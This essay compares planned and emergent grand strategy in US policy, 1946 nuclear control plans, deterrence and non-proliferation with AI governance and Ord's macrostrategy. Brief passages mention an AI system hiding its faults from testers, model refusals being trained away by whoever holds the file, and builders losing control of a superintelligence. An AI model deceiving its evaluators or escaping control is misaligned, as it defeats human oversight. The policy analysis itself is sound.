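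Nixon and Kissinger had the most elaborate design of the four. They sought better relations with both Moscow and Beijing, so that each would fear being left out. They offered the Soviet Union trade and arms agreements in return for restraint, and wanted regional allies to take over some American military burdens. They hid important talks from their own State Department to protect these moves from opponents at home. In *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 2* (McAllister, Gavin and colleagues, 2014), a discussion of Brands's book, the political scientist Joshua Rovner explains that Brands partly blames this secrecy for the strategy's collapse, because it left the officials who had to carry out the strategy uninformed. Brands ranks Reagan's grand strategy as perhaps the most successful since 1945, and considers Bush's response to al-Qaeda too ambitious.

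He concludes that grand strategy is worth pursuing but is "an iterative, continuous process" in which leaders keep the ultimate objective in view and adjust their plans along the way. James McAllister writes in his introduction to the roundtable that both advocates and critics of grand strategy can find support in these case studies.

### Presidents who count for both sides

In their books, Brands describes Truman as a grand strategist, while Popescu describes him as a president who mainly followed an emergent strategy. They also differ on Reagan, who is Brands's best example of planned strategy. In 2018 Popescu counted presidents from Truman to Reagan among those who had succeeded with emergent strategy.

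Brands and Popescu disagree less about what happened than about what counts as grand strategy. In Silove's terms, Brands looks for a grand principle and Popescu for a grand plan. The founding of NATO meets only Brands's standard. Kirss finds a related weakness in Popescu's case studies, which do not always separate changes of tactics from changes of strategy. Popescu admits that supporters of grand strategy allow for some learning along the way, so a change of tactics would not count against them, but a change of strategy would.

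The case studies give some support to a mixture of planning and adaptation, in which leaders keep a few ends and revise the means. But they don't really test one against the other, and even the mixture is hard to test unless a scholar decides, before looking at the results, how much revision would be too much.

### What the navy does all day

In *The End of Grand Strategy* (2017), Simon Reich and Peter Dombrowski studied military operations instead of classifying presidential administrations as successes or failures. According to Kirss, they chose their cases from the current work of the US Navy: its presence in the Persian Gulf and the Arctic Ocean, its exercises with other navies, and its efforts against pirates, drug traffickers and the spread of nuclear weapons technology. They concluded that no single grand strategy could direct all of this activity.

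They called the search for a single grand strategy vain and often counterproductive, because threats have become too varied for one set of ideas to guide commanders' response to each, and because a grand strategy that conflicts with what an operation requires causes struggles inside the bureaucracy that obstruct the operation.

Kirss admires Reich and Dombrowski's descriptions of naval work but thinks they left the theory largely untested. Commanders may not need guidance from a grand strategy if they have an operational strategy for the task at hand. And if bureaucratic conflict is the problem, the book should show who fought whom and what happened as a result. He adds that scholars such as Posen could object that piracy and drug trafficking do not directly threaten American security, so a grand strategy may be right to ignore them and concentrate on what matters most. Reich and Dombrowski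 can answer that small operations sometimes serve large purposes. Ships in the Persian Gulf, for example, could cut off China's oil in a war.

Their evidence does show that a grand strategy determines little of what sailors do on an ordinary day. A better test of its influence would be whether the navy consistently takes ships off anti-piracy patrols when a more important mission needs them.

### Whether grand strategy made the difference

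Kirss thinks Popescu's argument is sound as a whole, but that the case studies do not show that the choice between planning and adapting caused the results. One difficulty is deciding what counts as success, which depends partly on when a scholar writes. In 2018 he observed that the United States had spent enormous sums in Afghanistan for little benefit, but that the country had not again become a base for attacks on American soil. The Taliban retook Afghanistan three years later. The Vietnam War, by contrast, looks less like a failure in hindsight, because the United States went on to win the Cold War and now has good relations with Vietnam.

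It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. To judge whether Truman succeeded by adapting, we would want to compare him with a Truman who followed a plan, but Kirss sees no obvious way to say what that Truman would have done or whether the outcome would have differed. Domestic politics, military technology and the balance of power also affect results, and Popescu's method does little to separate their effects from those of strategy.

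Rovner's comparison of Nixon and Reagan, in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, shows how much circumstances matter. Although Reagan attacked Nixon's policy, both presidents wanted to persuade the Soviet Union to behave with more restraint and to build up American arms before negotiating. Both also made progress on one issue depend on progress on others. Brands rates their results very differently, but attributes much of the difference to their circumstances. Nixon took office during the Vietnam War, with a troubled economy and a Soviet arms build-up under way. By 1981 the Soviet economy was visibly failing, and Soviet advances abroad had made Americans more willing to support a tougher policy. If each president had faced the other's circumstances, their reputations as strategists might have been different.

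The cases aren't independent, because each president inherits the results of earlier strategies. Rovner asks whether Reagan could have won support for confrontation if Nixon had not already tried cooperation and seen it fail. An administration's score therefore partly reflects what earlier administrations did.

Rovner also points out that the book has no full case of a government that did not attempt grand strategy, which readers would need to see what grand strategy adds. Brands replied that Clinton's record shows the harm of not attempting it. The administration had trouble ranking its goals, dealing with conflicts between them, and setting consistent standards for using force. This is some evidence, but Popescu treats the same administration as an example of useful learning. Steven Metz, another roundtable member, notes that different cases would have led the book to different conclusions,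 and suggests Eisenhower as a case for comparing formal planning with more personal methods.

The evidence from other countries is just as mixed. Brands uses Germany before and during the First World War to show what happens when nobody considers how a state's decisions fit together. German leaders built a battle fleet, which made an enemy of Britain. Their plan to attack France through neutral Belgium brought Britain into the war. In 1917 they resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, which was almost certain to bring in the United States. Each decision made sense in narrow military terms. The example is powerful, but historians look for mistakes in Germany's decisions because it lost.

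Kirss describes a case in which a strategy worked as intended and still harmed the people who adopted it. After the First World War, Britain and France accepted the League of Nations and perhaps expected to shape it to their needs. One of its bodies, the Permanent Mandates Commission, supervised their rule over former German and Ottoman territories. Kirss cites the historian Susan Pedersen, who argues that the commission's work gradually weakened the legitimacy of empire, though few of its members wanted that. He again doubts that anyone can isolate the cause, because opinion might have turned against colonial rule without the commission.

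These studies give little reason to believe that formal planning reliably improves a state's results, and not much more reason to believe that adaptation does better. They cover only a few cases, most of them American. In 2025, Bennett found that scholars of grand strategy, though eager to be useful to governments, often said nothing about what makes a grand strategy effective. Kirss recommends asking smaller questions, such as how a grand strategy affects an ally's military spending, and setting a baseline for comparison before trying to answer them.

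### Mistakes that leave time to learn

Learning by trial and error works only if the actor survives its mistakes, recognises them, and can still change course. The presidents in these studies usually could. Rovner writes that America's military and economic advantages after the Cold War gave it a much greater margin of error, and Brands agrees that surplus power softened the effects of Clinton's mistakes. A weaker state that copied Clinton's methods might not have had time to learn from its mistakes.

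Even the United States came close to losing that margin. China's intervention in Korea caused one of the worst defeats in American military history and, Brands writes, led to fears of nuclear or even global war. Truman then refused to carry the war into China, and the fighting went on until 1953. He could correct his mistake because the war stayed limited, which did not depend on him alone. In Indochina, the mistake became apparent slowly, and the United States was deeply committed by the time the full consequences were clear.

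Some harm cannot be corrected afterward. Suppose a policy carries a 2 percent chance each year of an irreversible disaster. There is a 55 percent chance that thirty years will pass without one. Only a disaster would settle whether the policy was safe, and thirty years without one would be weak evidence, though the leaders responsible would probably feel that experience had proved them right. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the policy was perfectly safe or carried this risk should, after those thirty years, be only about 65 percent confident that it is safe.

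Historical case studies make this problem worse, because historians can write only about disasters that people survived. If the Korean War had become a general nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study Truman's flexibility. The record therefore contains many survivable gambles and few, if any, unsurvivable ones, which makes learning by trial and error look safer than it is.

This means that some decisions have to come before the evidence. Leaders need to decide in advance which outcomes they will not risk, keep well away from them, and experiment within those limits. They can also learn from near misses and from tests too small to do lasting damage. Detailed plans carry risks too, because planners can be wrong about the future, and a government that sticks to a mistaken plan may bring about the harm it wanted to avoid.

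How much an emergent strategy helps with AI depends on whether small failures resemble large ones. A developer whose model gives bad medical advice can withdraw it, find the cause and release a better one. But small trials would give no warning about a system that hid its faults from testers.

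## Nuclear weapons as a test of strategy for a dangerous technology

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case of governments planning for a technology whose worst failure nobody could undo. Between 1944 and 1949, scientists, officials and philosophers proposed giving the bomb to an international authority, using force to preserve the American monopoly, and uniting rival states under a world government. None of this happened. The United States and the Soviet Union instead built large arsenals, deterred each other, and worked, sometimes together, to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb.

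### Technology as a cause and an object of strategy

*The Oxford Handbook of Grand Strategy* treats technological change both as a source of grand strategy, in a chapter by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, and as a challenge that strategists will face in future. A technology can give a state power, as the atomic bomb did for the United States in 1945, or constrain it, as the bomb did once the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own. A state can also try to govern a technology by deciding who may have it, how fast it develops and what people may do with it.

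In an article summarised in *Technological Change*, Daniel Drezner argues that while technology affects world politics, world politics also affects how fast technology changes. The bomb is a clear example. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, quotes the physicist Otto Frisch as saying that he and his colleagues began work on such a weapon because they were at war and some German scientists had probably had the same idea. Drezner adds that new technology creates winners and losers. In 1945 the main winner was the American government, so every plan for control had to persuade it to give something up.

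### Plans for international control

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union before the atomic bomb was built. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Officials did little serious work on international control until after Hiroshima. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of this period for lessons about AI and other technologies, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) attribute the delay to secrecy and the pressure to end the war.

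The most detailed American plan came in March 1946 from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, then the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public electricity authority. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory, did much of the drafting. The drafters assumed inspection alone would fail, because uranium and reactors can be used to produce either electricity or bombs. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, they also worried that the people responsible for control would not know enough to recognise threats as they arose.

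The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own and run all the dangerous facilities. It would mine and refine all the raw material, operate its own reactors, and research weapons as well as power, so that its staff knew as much as the scientists in any national laboratory. Countries could still run civilian power stations under licence, using "denatured" fuel supplied by the authority. This fuel would be mixed with another isotope that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. Inspectors who found a national uranium mine would not have to work out its purpose, because no country could legally own one.

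The drafters also planned for betrayal by proposing to spread the authority's plants across several countries, so that if the system collapsed and each state seized the plants on its soil, none would gain a large lead. The United States would hand over its information, factories and finally its bombs in stages. The plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal and let him change it. Baruch presented his version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He told delegates that they had to choose between "the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His version left most mining and refining to private industry. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted permanent members of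 the Security Council to give up their veto in atomic matters.

Baruch's plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Americans would have learned what they most wanted to know before giving up anything important, and could then have walked out. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to continue.

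Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, violators would face punishment only under their own country's laws, and the veto would stay. The proposal required the United States, the only nuclear power, to disarm before it knew whether anyone else was building a bomb. In December the commission voted for the American plan by ten to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

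Historians disagree about how serious the American offer was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* describes it as an early, serious attempt at control. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks Baruch designed it as an "obvious propaganda ploy". It could have been both, since the people who wrote the original report believed in it and several of the later negotiators did not.

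### Why control failed

Baruch made the veto the centre of the dispute, but it was probably the least important part. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, war was the only sanction that could stop it, and the other powers could go to war whatever the voting rules were.

The order of the steps was an obstacle because one side had bombs and the other had none, so any sequence left one of them exposed for a time. Inspection raised a similar problem. To reassure Washington, inspectors had to be able to find a secret programme anywhere in the Soviet Union. But inspectors who could do that could also find targets for a preventive attack, and their presence might weaken a regime that depended on secrecy. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming to Moscow to threaten its existence.

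Neither side wanted an agreement badly enough to accept such risks. After August 1945, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials thought atomic bombs would make up for their shrinking army in Europe, and expected to keep the monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, dismissed Soviet industry as an oxcart beside an automobile in 1948, a year before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

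Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, and that better-informed policymaking would not have saved it. They think it might have succeeded only in a very different world, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating, or if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. This seems right, although they admit that they studied a single case and that most of their evidence is American.

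They also describe the policy as "muddling through" rather than grand strategy. In January 1946 American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied heavily on denatured fuel, which other scientists criticised as impractical soon after the report became public. In Silove's terms, the United States had a grand plan, but its leaders didn't hold the matching principle. They had adopted a radical proposal as official policy because the bomb and the war had frightened people, and their support faded within months.

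### Monopoly by force, or a world government

In his 1945 essay *The Bomb and Civilization*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed an international authority that would control all uranium and be the only maker of bombs, much the same goal as that of the Acheson-Lilienthal report. He differed on the means, arguing that the United States should use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except at home and among close military allies. "If one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief", he wrote, and would end in American victory.

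Zaidi and Dafoe list generals, columnists and strategists who went further and favoured preventive war before the Soviet Union had a bomb, among them Curtis LeMay, who later led America's bomber force. In 1949 a military analyst, George Fielding Eliot, wanted an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. A man who heard Russell speak remembered him calling for an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe describe his proposal as a threat of war meant to bring about peace. A threat differs from an attack because it succeeds only if the other side gives in, but anyone who makes one needs to decide beforehand what to do if the other side refuses.

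Albert Einstein thought the wars would be long. He argued that the United States could not force a Soviet surrender without invading across Europe and Asia, and would then have to rebuild western Europe and police the Soviet Union for generations. The size of the American stockpile supports his view. The United States had seven bombs in 1946, too few to destroy Soviet power, and by the time it had more than a hundred, in 1949, the Soviet Union had tested one of its own. Russell's strategy depended on the United States having enough bombs to be decisive while it was still the only country with any, and that may never have been the case. The strategy also needed the consent of the American public, which wanted its soldiers home.

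Einstein proposed a federal world government. He saw three options: preventive war, an armed peace between nuclear rivals, and an offer of federation that the Soviet bloc could join later. He rejected the first two because he thought both would "lead inevitably to a war" that destroyed civilisation. The State Department scornfully remarked that the man who had popularised the fourth dimension "could think in only two of them" when it came to world government. Edward Teller, who later helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, also supported world government for a time.

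The joke did not address the real weakness in Einstein's argument. He thought the Soviet bloc might refuse at first, and hoped that time and events during a period of armed peace would change its policy. His goal was clear, but his plan for reaching it needed the armed peace to last, and he had already rejected armed peace as certain to end in war.

### Deterrence instead

The armed peace has lasted so far. Its logic, which scholars call the nuclear revolution, rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. A state with this ability doesn't need to defeat an attacker, because the attacker knows that even a successful first strike would lead to its own destruction. When two rivals both have this ability, the condition is called mutual assured destruction.

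This has probably made leaders more cautious, but decades without a nuclear war are only weak evidence that the risk was low. Convergence Analysis points out that deterrence works only if the leaders of nuclear states behave more or less rationally.

Theorists also concluded that if a few survivable weapons are enough to deter, a larger arsenal is a waste of money. They thought the spread of nuclear weapons should make states more careful, so Washington need not worry much about it. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential theorist of this school, thought that American opposition would fail anyway to stop countries that felt insecure and believed the bomb would help.

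The historian Francis Gavin shows in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) how far American policy departed from these conclusions. The United States faced almost no danger of conquest, yet it spent more on nuclear weapons than anyone else. Even after accepting equal numbers with the Soviet Union around 1970, it paid for more accurate missiles, missile defences, and ways of tracking Soviet submarines, all of which would be most useful in a first strike. Gavin argues that American leaders resisted the nuclear revolution because they did not want to be vulnerable or lose their freedom of action. His evidence shows that the theory predicts American behaviour badly, but the theory could still be right about how much is enough, because the United States may have bought more than it needed. Waltz thought American estimates of what deterrence required were "absurdly high".

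### Strategies of inhibition

*Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) argues that since 1945 the United States has made extraordinary efforts to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the effects when they spread anyway. Gavin regards this as a third American grand strategy, alongside containment of the Soviet Union and openness, the promotion of a liberal economic and political order. The United States applied this strategy to friends as well as enemies, which neither containment nor openness can easily explain.

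The tools are legal, coercive and reassuring. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Coercion includes sanctions, threats and preventive military action. Security guarantees are meant to make a bomb unnecessary, so Gavin sees alliances with countries such as West Germany as partly a way to keep those allies non-nuclear. The effort could continue after a country had built a weapon. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), a discussion of Gavin's article and related work, describes how the United States pressed Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their weapons hidden and untested.

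Gavin's main evidence that inhibition worked is the small number of nuclear states. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, but when Gavin wrote in 2015 there were nine. *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* (2019) lists Brazil, Italy, Japan, Romania, South Korea and Sweden among the countries that had nuclear ambitions. Gavin also warns that a simple count leaves out a lot, because a country may stop just short of a bomb and keep the ability to finish one quickly.

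The low number of nuclear states doesn't by itself show that American policy kept it low. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work the forum also covers, argue that most states joined the treaty willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. The United States and the Soviet Union had to coerce only the few that still wanted a bomb. Enforcement also mattered to the willing majority, because a country can give up the bomb much more easily if it expects its neighbours to do the same. On this account, American pressure was one of several causes, and it needed Soviet help.

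Leopoldo Nuti, a historian in the forum, objects that Gavin makes American policy look too continuous. In the late 1950s the United States shared some nuclear weapons and knowledge with its NATO allies. This increased European interest in the bomb and left American control of some weapons dangerously weak, even if it can be described as a way to discourage the allies from building their own. Nuti thinks that Washington put non-proliferation first only in the 1960s, when Soviet missiles could reach American cities and a war started by an ally might destroy the United States. If he is right, fear of the Soviet arsenal explains much of what Gavin attributes to inhibition.

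Julia Macdonald asks what Gavin's concept excludes if it covers civilian nuclear cooperation, weapons on allied soil and nuclear sharing as well as treaties and sanctions. Although Brands, another reviewer, finds Gavin's case plausible, he notes that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter's defence secretary said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Brands also wonders whether allies such as South Korea refrained from building nuclear weapons because of an American promise or because American troops were stationed there.

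On the evidence, inhibition was a lasting pattern in US policy and, from the mid-1960s, a high priority. The evidence that it was an independent grand strategy is weaker, because in Pakistan the United States gave up inhibition for the sake of containment.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Convergence Analysis, like Zaidi and Dafoe, compares nuclear weapons with AI and finds large differences. Some make control harder, but one might make it easier.

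Nuclear production is fairly visible today because satellites and inspectors can look for mines, enrichment plants, reactors and tests. In 1949, before there were satellites, the first Soviet test surprised most American analysts. Large data centres are visible too, but one training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one serving ordinary customers. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see what the machines were doing, which would expose commercial and military secrets. Nuclear inspection raised the same problem in 1946. The problem would be less severe if engineers could build a way to confirm one agreed fact, such as the amount of computing used in a training run, without revealing the rest.

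The comparison between nuclear weapons and AI is weakest on copying. The Soviet Union had a spy inside the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, and printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the official American account of how the bomb was made. The Soviets still needed four years and a huge industrial effort to build one. Scientists at the time tried to explain that there was no single "atomic secret" to steal. A trained AI model is a computer file, and a thief with enough chips can run it at once. A strategy of inhibition for AI would therefore have to protect the files as well as restrict the hardware. Reversal would also be much harder. Inspectors could account for the nuclear material after South Africa dismantled its bombs, but nobody can prove that a state has deleted every copy of a file.

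Convergence Analysis calls nuclear weapons a single-use technology and AI a general-purpose one. That is true of a finished bomb, but the planners of 1946 were dealing with atomic energy, which they refused to ban because many people expected it to provide cheap electricity and new medicines. Those benefits were mostly hopes, whereas AI already has great economic value, so any limit on it would immediately sacrifice some of that value. The failure of denatured fuel is also a warning about AI safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the model file can often train the refusals away. Anyone proposing a plan for AI that depends on separating safe uses from dangerous ones needs to show that a determined user cannot undo the separation.

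Governments owned the bomb from the start, while private companies are building most advanced AI. Zaidi and Dafoe expect those companies to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. This probably underrates governments' power over chips and sales. But a treaty between two governments would do little until each had passed laws to control its own companies, and in 1946 a domestic dispute hindered work on international control. American scientists spent far more energy that year on whether civilians or soldiers should run the national programme than on the international plan.

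The danger of accidents during development is the difference that might help. A few Manhattan Project scientists wondered whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, but the worry proved unfounded. A state that built bombs did not have to fear that they would escape its control. The builders of a superintelligence might lose control of it and harm themselves along with everyone else. Suppose each of two rival states values a step ahead in the race at 10 and a loss of control, by either side, at minus 100. Whatever its rival does, a state gains 10 by building a system rather than holding back, but it also adds some chance of a loss of control. It should build if it thinks that added chance is below 10 percent and hold back if it thinks the chance is higher.

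At a 5 percent risk, both states would build and end up worse off than if neither had, so both would gain from an agreement. If they both believed the risk was 20 percent, neither would need a treaty to stop. But they may disagree, and a state that believes the risk is 2 percent will go ahead however worried its rival is. In 1945 everyone could see photographs of Hiroshima, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks of AI are more subtle and depend more on theory, so better evidence could help cooperation more with AI than it could have with the bomb.

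They also observe that additional nuclear weapons add much less value once a state can retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops helping. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Gavin's evidence shows that the United States kept seeking an advantage long after it could retaliate. Some strategists now want to use deterrence against rivals' AI projects, but it only partly applies to AI. A threat can influence a government that is deciding whether to build a system, but it may have no effect on a system that its makers no longer control.

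Partial measures have the best record. The UN Atomic Energy Commission closed in 1952 without an agreement, and in 1957 governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for AI than a powerful monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, adds that the American-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s led to stronger treaties later. Both points fit the history of inhibition, in which the superpowers cooperated to stop the bomb from spreading while aiming thousands of bombs at each other. But partial measures had decades to accumulate, and they worked partly because fissile material is scarce and hard to make. Advanced chips may play that role for AI as long as few companies can make them and dangerous models need a great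 many.

The need to prepare early is the other lesson that doesn't depend on the physics. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, set out the problem of controlling the bomb in April 1945, but detailed work on it began only after Hiroshima. By the time Acheson and Lilienthal's committee finished in March 1946, a Soviet spy ring had been discovered in Canada and Soviet troops had stayed in Iran past their deadline for leaving. An earlier plan would probably have failed too, given what Stalin wanted. But if a future accident makes governments briefly willing to accept strict control of AI, they will have little time to work out what inspectors may see, which side discloses first, and what happens to a country that cheats.

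## Strategy for humanity as a whole

The people who planned for control of the atomic bomb in 1946 wanted rival governments to act together against one danger. Some philosophers have since asked what humanity would do about every danger of that size, over thousands of years, if it could act as one. They call the study of these questions macrostrategy. Its best-known product is the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's "grand strategy for humanity".

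### Macrostrategy and the crucial consideration

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed in 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its researchers, gives two definitions of macrostrategy. Bostrom defines it as the study of how present actions may be connected to long-term outcomes for humanity. Sandberg defines it as "investigating which crucial considerations are shaping what is at stake" for humanity's future. Both definitions assume that people can study such outcomes with some rigour and learn something that helps them decide. Sandberg writes that the institute spent much of its time asking how far this was true.

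A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that would overturn a whole direction of effort rather than just adjust it. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares it to a hiker's discovery that the magnet in their compass has come loose. The hiker had been working out how much water to carry and how to follow the compass more exactly, but reading the needle more carefully no longer helps.

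Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" contains a good example, an argument that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of spreading into space quickly. It starts from the view that what matters is the total well-being of everyone who will ever live. Other stars could support enormous numbers of people, so each year they go unused is a loss, which seems to favor expanding as fast as possible. But a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates that delay loses about one part in five billion a year, as galaxies recede beyond reach. At that rate, reducing the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth as much as reaching the stars fifty million years sooner.

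This argument favours waiting only if waiting makes people safer. Suppose humanity runs a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe every year in its present condition. Each year of delay then loses ten million times as much to that risk as to the receding galaxies. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, distinguished state risks, which last as long as a dangerous condition does and so call for speed, from transition risks, which come from a particular change and call for care. Large nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, and building a superintelligence poses a transition risk.

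The field is still tiny, with only dozens of people doing dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI, by the estimate of *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide describes a loosely connected set of efforts with no agreed name. Researchers look for problems that others have missed, rank the known ones, and try to work out what a good future would be like. 80,000 Hours most wants to see work on AI, and names the research group Forethought as the clearest example. The philosopher William MacAskill works there, and Forethought's list of his articles, *William MacAskill*, includes essays from January 2026 on world government and on a global convention to govern very rapid AI progress.

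80,000 Hours also credits the field with a record of influence, which is much easier to observe than accuracy. For instance, Bostrom and Carl Shulman were early to ask whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and some AI companies now study the question.

### Macrostrategy beside grand strategy

| | Grand strategy | Macrostrategy |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Usually a state, whose government can give orders | Humanity in theory; in practice, researchers who advise donors, companies and officials |
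| Opponent | Usually a rival state | Often none, although rivalry between states makes many hazards worse |
| Instruments | Armed forces, diplomacy, money | Research, grants and persuasion, and through them whatever governments and companies can do |
| Time | Years to decades | Centuries to billions of years |
| Feedback | Slow and hard to interpret | Almost none about the final results |

The most important difference is in feedback. Truman learned within weeks that advancing through North Korea had been a mistake. A researcher who recommends a policy for its effects in the year 3000 will never find out whether it worked. 80,000 Hours warns that the AI systems and political conditions these researchers theorise about often don't exist yet, which makes it hard to check conclusions against reality. Researchers can observe short-term results, such as whether a government adopts a safeguard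 and whether the safeguard catches anything, but those results only help if the theory linking them to the distant future is correct.

### Ord's three phases

In a talk given before his book came out, Ord (2019) asked what kind of plan would give humanity the best chance of achieving its full potential. He divided his answer into three phases.

The first phase is to reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. This means dealing with known threats and building norms and institutions that can handle ones nobody has thought of yet. The second phase is the long reflection, when people compare the futures open to them before taking steps they can't reverse, such as redesigning human biology. In the third phase, they pursue the future they have chosen.

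Supporters of the long reflection disagree about how long it should be. Ord told Fitch that it could last for centuries, as a public conversation that people could join or ignore. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million years of reflection. He wants this much time because even very able people can be confidently wrong about morality. Aristotle defended slavery, and people today probably make equally serious mistakes. Since civilisation may last for billions of years, MacAskill compares 10,000 years of thought to a person spending a few minutes choosing a career.

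Looking ahead to the later phases shows which questions can wait, Ord explained in *The Precipice*, a 2020 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Nobody has to work out what goodness is yet, because the task for now is to avoid the futures that are "clearly among the worst". People who would never agree on a utopia can therefore still cooperate on safety.

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He attributes most of that risk to engineered pandemics, AI and dangers nobody has foreseen, and puts the chance of a catastrophe from natural causes, such as volcanic eruptions, at only about one in 10,000. He presents these as rough judgements and doesn't expect every reader to share them.

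Ord's scheme, which he describes as a plan, is closest to what Silove calls a grand principle, because it sets an end and an order of priorities but leaves the details open. A grand principle needs leaders who hold it, and this one remains a proposal that no government has adopted. Parts of it have reached officials, however. 80,000 Hours reports that the UN Secretary-General's office invited Ord to advise on existential risk, and that he contributed to a UN report calling for AI regulation and new international institutions. Ord also says much more about what security would be than about how to achieve it. Writers on AI call an account of how to achieve it a theory of victory.

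### The arithmetic of security

"Low and stays low" is a stricter condition than it sounds. Suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 1 percent a year and never changes. The chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.37. The risk over the century is therefore about 63 percent, and over a long enough period catastrophe is practically certain. (One in six per century, Ord's estimate, is equivalent to a little under 0.2 percent a year.)

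Now suppose the risk is 1 percent a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The yearly risks add up to 10 percent in the first decade, 5 percent in the second and 2.5 percent in the third, and the total never exceeds 20 percent. The true chance of a catastrophe is slightly lower, about 18 percent over all time, because a catastrophe in one year rules out another in any later year.

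*AMA*, a page of readers' questions for Ord, gives the general rule. If the risk in year *i* is *p*ᵢ, and no single year makes catastrophe certain, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. A falling risk isn't always enough. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year, a half of 1 percent in the second, a third of 1 percent in the third, and so on, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually, although the total risk after a million years is only about 13 percent. A constant risk can also be acceptable if it is small enough. One chance in 100 trillion each year adds up to about 1 percent over a trillion years. For any decision today, the risk over the next few centuries matters more than whether the sum is finite.

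The halving example also shows why Ord puts safety first. More than half of the total risk falls in the first decade. If the decline starts ten years late, the total rises from 18 to 26 percent.

None of this shows that anyone can make the risk fall. Ord is hopeful because some work, such as building better institutions, reduces risk in every later period, and because the number of dangerous technologies to discover may be limited. One of the readers in *AMA* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who is more pessimistic. He thinks war will keep recurring and powerful weapons will eventually spread widely, so a very violent war will happen given enough time. Ord's hope depends on institutions that keep working for centuries, and there are few examples of those.

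### Nobody decides for humanity

Humanity has no government or treasury, and nobody can make a promise on its behalf. Ord knows this, but in a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), he says he finds it useful to treat humanity as "a coherent agent" and ask what people would do if they were well enough coordinated and cared about humanity's long-term interests.

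Thinking of humanity as a single agent is a good way to notice neglected problems. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the Biological Weapons Convention has a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant, and no sensible agent in charge of the whole world would choose that. This approach is less useful for deciding what to do, because the best move for a coordinated humanity may be a bad move for one member of an uncoordinated one. In 1946, a coordinated humanity would have put all uranium under a single authority, but Truman and Stalin each had to decide what to do knowing that the other might cheat.

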